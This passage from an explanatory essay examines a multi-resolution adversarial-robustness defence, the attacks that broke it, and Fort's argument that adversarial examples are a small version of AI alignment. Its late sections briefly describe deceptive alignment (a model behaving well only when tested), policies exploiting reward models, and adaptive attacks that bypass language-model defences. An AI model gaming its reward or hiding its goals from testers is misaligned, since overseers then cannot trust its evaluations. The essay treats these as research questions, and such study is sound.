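The objection has some merit, because more layers could make a joint attack harder. But the critics' model was not obviously weak by the paper's own measure, since it scored 61.8% on CIFAR-10 before they strengthened the attack, compared with 53.12% for the paper's single self-ensemble. Fort also gives no sample size for his figure and doesn't describe the attack step by step, so nobody can tell whether the critics' full sequence would have pushed it lower. Taken at face value, "more than 20%" is better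 than 14%, but it is less than half of the 48% in the original paper. Fort and the critics therefore agree that most of the reported robustness on CIFAR-100 disappears under adaptive attack, but disagree about how much remains.

Jabary's reproduction is a partial check from outside the dispute. Jabary first rebuilt the defence from the paper's description, then switched to the original code when it was released. The thesis compares models with and without three additions to training: the random disturbances, shuffling the order of the resolutions, and light adversarial training. In preliminary tests of all eight combinations, the model with all three additions did best. The detailed results cover only CIFAR-10, partly because the model needed graphics processors with at least 80 gigabytes of memory.

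Without the additions, accuracy fell close to zero when PGD targeted the final or intermediate layers, but the same attacks did only minor damage once the additions were included. The thesis's main experiments used all three together, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from adversarial training, but it is the only one of the three with a long record of surviving strong attacks.

Jabary also found that attacks aimed at the ensemble's combined output were generally ineffective, and counted this in its favour. Given the transfer results, this is weak evidence of robustness, because an attack that follows CrossMax's gradients would also fail if those gradients were misleading.

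Another of Jabary's experiments uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain its result. It overlays images with semi-transparent coloured shapes, modelled on the patterns in some online tests for telling people from bots. These changes far exceed the 8/255 bound, though Jabary could still identify every picture at the highest opacity tested, about half of the maximum. The self-ensemble with all three additions kept more than 50% accuracy at that opacity. An ordinary network trained on such patterns reached nearly 80%, but only against the ones it had trained on, while the self-ensemble stayed robust to all of them. However, the patterns were not optimised against the model for each image, so the experiment measures tolerance of heavy visual clutter more than resistance to an attacker.

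Zhang and colleagues did not attack the combination of three self-ensembles that produced the 72% and 48%, or the adversarially trained versions with 78% and 51%. There is little reason to expect the three-model combination to do much better, because it adds another layer of CrossMax to models of the kind the critics broke, and in Jordan's test CrossMax across separate models added nothing once the attack came from the standard ensemble. The adversarially trained versions are harder to predict. They probably retain more robustness than the others, but someone would have to run the corrected attack on them and on an ordinary ResNet152 with the same light adversarial training before crediting the multi-resolution design.

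## Does seeing more like a person make a model robust, and would that help align AI?

Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted a classifier that agrees with people about what an image shows, even when an attacker is looking for disagreements. They worked from the idea that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that look meaningful to people, which they call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis. Their own defence is a good test of this hypothesis, because attacks on it do produce such changes, yet the corrected attack left it with only 11% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

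### Pictures made by attacking a model

The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from attacks that can change an image by a very large amount or without limit. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a uniform grey image and changed it over 400 gradient steps to make their CIFAR-100 model assign it to a chosen class. This produces noise with an ordinary ResNet152, but it produced recognisable objects with their model. They printed four results for each of the 100 classes to show that they had not picked the best ones. When the attack started from photographs, it split a pear into two apples by adding an edge, and turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and spiky.

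Pictures made by attacking the multi-resolution model also worked on other models. An ordinary ResNet152 classified an apple made this way as an apple, and so did the adversarially trained model by Wang and colleagues that led the CIFAR-100 leaderboard. When apples were made by attacking either of those two models, only the attacked model classified them as apples.

But the same comparison is a problem for the hypothesis. Attacks on the multi-resolution defence gave better pictures than attacks on the model by Wang and colleagues, which gave only suggestive patterns, yet the defence keeps only about a third as much robust accuracy.

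Fort and Lakshminarayanan also turned the multi-resolution idea round and applied it to the attack. They wrote the perturbation as a sum of small images enlarged to full size,

P = Σ_r U_r(P_r),

where P_r has r × r pixels and U_r enlarges it, and they adjusted all the P_r at once. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full image, each step of size η changes the image by

−η · Σ_r U_r U_rᵀ g.

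With the simplest kind of enlargement, U_rᵀ adds up the gradient over each block of pixels and U_r copies the total to every pixel in the block. Fine noise mostly cancels and broad shapes survive, as in the defence's own low-resolution copies.

This was enough to turn ordinary classifiers into crude image generators. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked seven standard ImageNet classifiers together, adding random shifts and noise at each step, and got pictures that a person can recognise. Aiming for a mixture of "geyser" and "lakeside" produced a blend of the two scenes. They did the same with CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into vectors and scores how well they match by the angle between the vectors. When they optimised a portrait of Isaac Newton towards the words "Albert Einstein", the face changed but the composition stayed the same. Images made this way also misled commercial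 vision models of 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.

A commenter on Fort's work pointed out that the CLIP method is nearly the same as VQGAN+CLIP, a popular way to generate images in 2021. VQGAN+CLIP also followed the gradient of CLIP's matching score, averaged over random alterations of the picture, but it adjusted an image generator's compressed code instead of the pixels. One common alteration blacked out everything except a random rectangle, which may likewise have pushed the search towards large-scale structure.

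The generators weaken the hypothesis, because the classifiers behind them had no defence. The same network can yield noise or a recognisable picture depending on how the attacker sets up the search. The multi-resolution classifier has part of that set-up built into its input. Its gradient passes back through the shrinking and enlarging steps, so each low-resolution copy contributes a broad, smooth pattern. Some of the smoothness in the grey-image experiment therefore comes from the resizing. But resizing alone can't produce an apple, so the network must have learned something about the shape of apples.

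### Do meaningful gradients bring robustness?

Researchers already had good evidence that robust models tend to have meaningful gradients, which is the reverse of the hypothesis. They first saw this in adversarially trained networks, and Kaur, Cohen and Lipton also found it under randomised smoothing in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019). This evidence leaves open whether a model with meaningful gradients must be robust.

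Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this directly by training the gradients themselves. For each training image and each class, they took a target direction g that should make the image look more like that class, and minimised

classification loss + λ · Σ_classes [1 − cos(∇ₓ f_class(x), g)].

The best target directions came from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The classifier never trained on an attacked image. These are the results for a ResNet18 at the standard bound of 8/255:

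| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 74.36% | 0.00% |
| Aligned gradients | 78.56% | 23.97% | 55.94% | 8.24% |
| Adversarial training | 82.49% | 37.59% | 52.92% | 14.63% |

Ganz and colleagues conclude that aligned gradients improve robustness, and they found that increasing λ made the gradients more meaningful and the network more robust. This supports a weak version of the hypothesis. But the network is much less robust than it would be with adversarial training, and the 24% figure may be too high because most of AutoAttack relies on the gradients that this training changes.

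An earlier defence fits the same pattern. The method in *ME-Net* (2019) deletes random pixels, estimates the missing values, and classifies the result. The paper reports better robustness than previous methods. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested it in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The original attack left one version with 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and averaging the gradient over 40 random masks cut that to 15%. They then attacked the underlying classifier on its own, could not get its accuracy below 10%, and found its gradients "highly interpretable". They called this remarkable for a network with no adversarial training, and it is very close to the result for the multi-resolution defence.

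Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation for these results in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. Realistic images fill only a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. Moving along the surface turns one plausible image into another, while moving off it adds something like static. They proved that, for very small random noise, a model is much less sensitive to off-surface changes than to changes in general if and only if its gradient lies almost entirely along the surface. Such a gradient looks meaningful because following it produces plausible images. They found this kind of robustness in models trained adversarially, with noise, or with a penalty on large gradients. Fort and Lakshminarayanan train with heavy noise, which may be a large part of why their gradients look meaningful.

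The property concerns how a model's sensitivity divides between directions, and says little about how far an image is from the nearest error. A linear classifier makes this plain. Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by

s(x) = w · x + b, with s(x) > 0.

The gradient is w for every image, and the smallest change per pixel value that removes the lead is s(x) / Σᵢ|wᵢ|. Lowering b can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to the image without changing the gradient. So even if w looks meaningful, we can't tell from w alone whether the attacker needs to change pixel values by 2 steps out of 255 or by 20.

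Before their attack, Zhang and colleagues regarded the pictures as perhaps the most convincing sign that the defence worked, because an attack that can draw a cat from nothing almost certainly has useful gradients. That inference holds for large changes, where hundreds of steps can average out the noise, but it fails for changes within 8/255, where the loss surface is spiky. Some of their successful attacks within that bound made clearly interpretable changes, such as making a cat look more like a dog, but others did not.

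### The lecture demonstration

Fort argues that some of the successful attacks changed what people see, so a benchmark that counts them as failures of the model is too strict. In November 2024 he showed a lecture audience at EPFL, a Swiss university, two images that he had attacked within 8/255 using the 54-layer model. The attacks had changed the model's classification of one image from house to road, and of the other from sea to mountain. The audience chose from a short list of classes and consistently picked the attacker's class.

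The claim is plausible for some images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fits its label, and attacks on a more human-like model might do this more often. But the rate would have to be far higher to explain the accuracy the defence loses under attack. On CIFAR-100, the critics' model fell from 64% accuracy on clean images to 14% under attack, a loss of 50 images in every 100. If ten of those no longer fit their labels, the other 40 would still be errors.

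Two images are too few to establish a rate, and Fort chose them from the successes. CIFAR images are also so small that a blurry house may be hard to recognise even in the original. A short list of labels makes agreement more likely, and people answering together in a hall can influence each other.

A controlled study would draw successful attacks at random and fix their number in advance. Each participant would see only one version of a picture: the original, the attacked one, or one with random noise of the same size. They would answer alone, either from the full list of classes or in their own words, and could say "can't tell". The main measure would be how much more often people name the attacker's target class for the attacked version than for the other two. The study would also need attacks on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, to test whether the multi-resolution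 model fails in a more human way than those networks do.

### From vision to alignment

Fort thinks the stakes go well beyond image labels. In an essay of August 2024 he argued that adversarial examples are a small version of the problem of aligning AI, meaning getting AI systems to act on human values and intentions. The argument has five steps:

1. People recognise objects without being able to state the rule they use, so developers convey it to a machine through labelled examples. They convey human values in a similarly indirect way.
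2. In spaces with very many dimensions, failures can be so rare that nobody meets one by chance, yet so numerous that anyone who searches will find one.
3. Tests on a fixed set of cases therefore miss them, and only an active search reveals them.
4. Finding failures and correcting them one at a time, as Fort describes adversarial training, cannot keep up with the number of possible failures.
5. Vision is more constrained than alignment and has established benchmarks. It is probably much easier, and has to be solved along the way.

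The claim about rare failures has the best support. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. The network made no errors on 10 million random test points, but a search found points on one sphere that it assigned to the other. Very capable systems can have this problem too. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. An opponent trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo beat it in 97% of games.

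The comparison between labels and values is looser. People agree on what a tortoise looks like, and a benchmark can assume that a picture keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than 8/255. Nobody has a similar rule for which changes to a plan leave it equally good. Nicholas Carlini, one of the critics who broke the defence, says in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that it is hard to write down a function that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for a bomb and 0 otherwise. This makes alignment harder than vision, as Fort says, but a method that relies on exact labels and a perturbation bound may have neither in alignment.

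Fort is too harsh when he describes adversarial training as patching errors one by one, because adversarially trained models also resist new attacks on images they never trained on. His objection to the amount of computation is stronger, since the method needs a lot even for tiny images. Defences for language models have also done badly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 of them, with success rates above 90% for most.

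### Are people free of such failures?

Fort uses human vision as proof that a better solution exists. He believes no small change to a picture of a cat could make a person see a rocket, even if an attacker could compute gradients through the brain.

Nobody can run that attack, but there is partial evidence against him. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that adversarial images partly fool people who see them only briefly, for around 40 to 60 milliseconds by Fort's account. Fort and Lakshminarayanan speculate that a brief glimpse gives the brain only one or a few frames, much like an ordinary network, and that a longer look corrects the error. This fits their design, but they did not test it. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues found in 2023 that perturbations made to fool networks also bias people's choices, though this effect is much weaker than the confident errors that networks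 make.

Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo adversarially trained networks on larger images, then used them to design image changes meant to affect human perception. People saw each picture for up to 0.8 seconds. The designed changes altered what they reported seeing, while random changes of the same size had no effect. The researchers use the term "wormholes" for these short routes, in which a small change to an image moves it from one category to another.

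Gaziv and colleagues measured the size of their changes as the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values, with those values scaled from 0 to 1, and went up to 30. That is modest compared with the distance between two typical ImageNet photographs, which is about 130, but changing every value in such an image by 8/255, the standard bound, gives only about 12. The wormholes therefore show that surprisingly small changes can redirect human perception, but not that people fail within the standard bound. It is also debatable whether people are making a mistake when the picture now contains features of the other animal.

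Anecdotes are even weaker evidence. One commenter on Fort's essay recalled two almost identical portraits, one clearly of a man and the other clearly of a woman. Another commenter looked at a linked example of this kind and took about 45 seconds to list differences in the hairline, eyes, mouth and jaw.

The wormholes count slightly against Fort's defence of human vision. But they are good news for the prospect of robust machines, since networks that can predict what will sway a person must have learned something close to human categories. These networks learned them through adversarial training, which Fort considers a dead end. A harder worry is that human judgements about what is good may also have adversarial examples, in which case a machine that copied those judgements perfectly would inherit them.

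### Who is the attacker in alignment?

Fort compares the failures that fixed tests miss to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing because it is pursuing some other goal. A good test score is misleading in both cases, but the causes differ. With images, the attacker is a person outside the model who chooses its input. The classifier doesn't know that it is being tested and has no reason to hide anything. A deceptive model might handle every difficult input correctly as long as it recognised the test, so making it robust to altered inputs would not reveal its goal.

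Carlini argues more narrowly that if an adversary tries and fails to make a model misbehave, the model will not misbehave by accident either. This is a good reason to test against attackers even where none are expected. But the inference holds only for the inputs the adversary was allowed to use, and only if the adversary searched well.

FAR.AI identifies a closer match, in which the attacker is the training process. Many alignment proposals use a helper model to train or check the main one. In a common method, the helper is a reward model that learns to predict human ratings, and the main model is trained to score highly on it. That training searches for outputs with high scores, and the reward model will overrate some of them. Reward models have given high scores to gibberish, for example. FAR.AI rates the risk of exploitation as high for this method and lower for training that imitates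 human examples. It is less worried about a main model that is well aligned but exploitable, which would not necessarily be dangerous.

One reply is that a reward model doesn't have to be right about every possible output, only about those the main model currently produces. If people keep rating fresh outputs, they can correct each exploit as it appears, so a less robust reward model just needs more ratings. FAR.AI answers that the number of ratings could become impractically large, and that explicit adversarial training has not removed vulnerabilities either. How robust a reward model must be for alignment therefore depends partly on how quickly human feedback can correct it, which experiments on image classifiers do not measure.

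### Does vision have to come first?

Even if alignment is a harder problem of the same form as adversarial examples, it doesn't follow that the vision problem must be solved first. That would be true only if every workable approach to alignment depended on a solution for vision or produced one. Developers might instead limit what a fooled system can do, keep people involved in important decisions, or avoid training a model against a helper that it can exploit.

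Fort supports his call to action by quoting Carlini, who says that the field wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere, and that alignment researchers have a harder problem and less time. Carlini ends his talk with nearly the same lines but gives the opposite advice. He tells alignment researchers to choose problems that don't also require them to solve adversarial examples, because otherwise they are going to lose.

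FAR.AI reached a similar view in 2023. It put the chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms society at 20%, of solving it afterwards at 45%, and of never solving it at 35%. These are subjective guesses, but they are why FAR.AI prefers alignment methods that still work when some of their components are vulnerable.

Vision can still be a useful place to test ideas, even if it isn't a required step. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers works, and doubts that anyone can do this for language models. When an idea fails on images, researchers can see and measure the failure quickly, as they did with the multi-resolution defence. Success on images would be weaker evidence, because an alignment method would still have to work without agreed labels or a perturbation bound.
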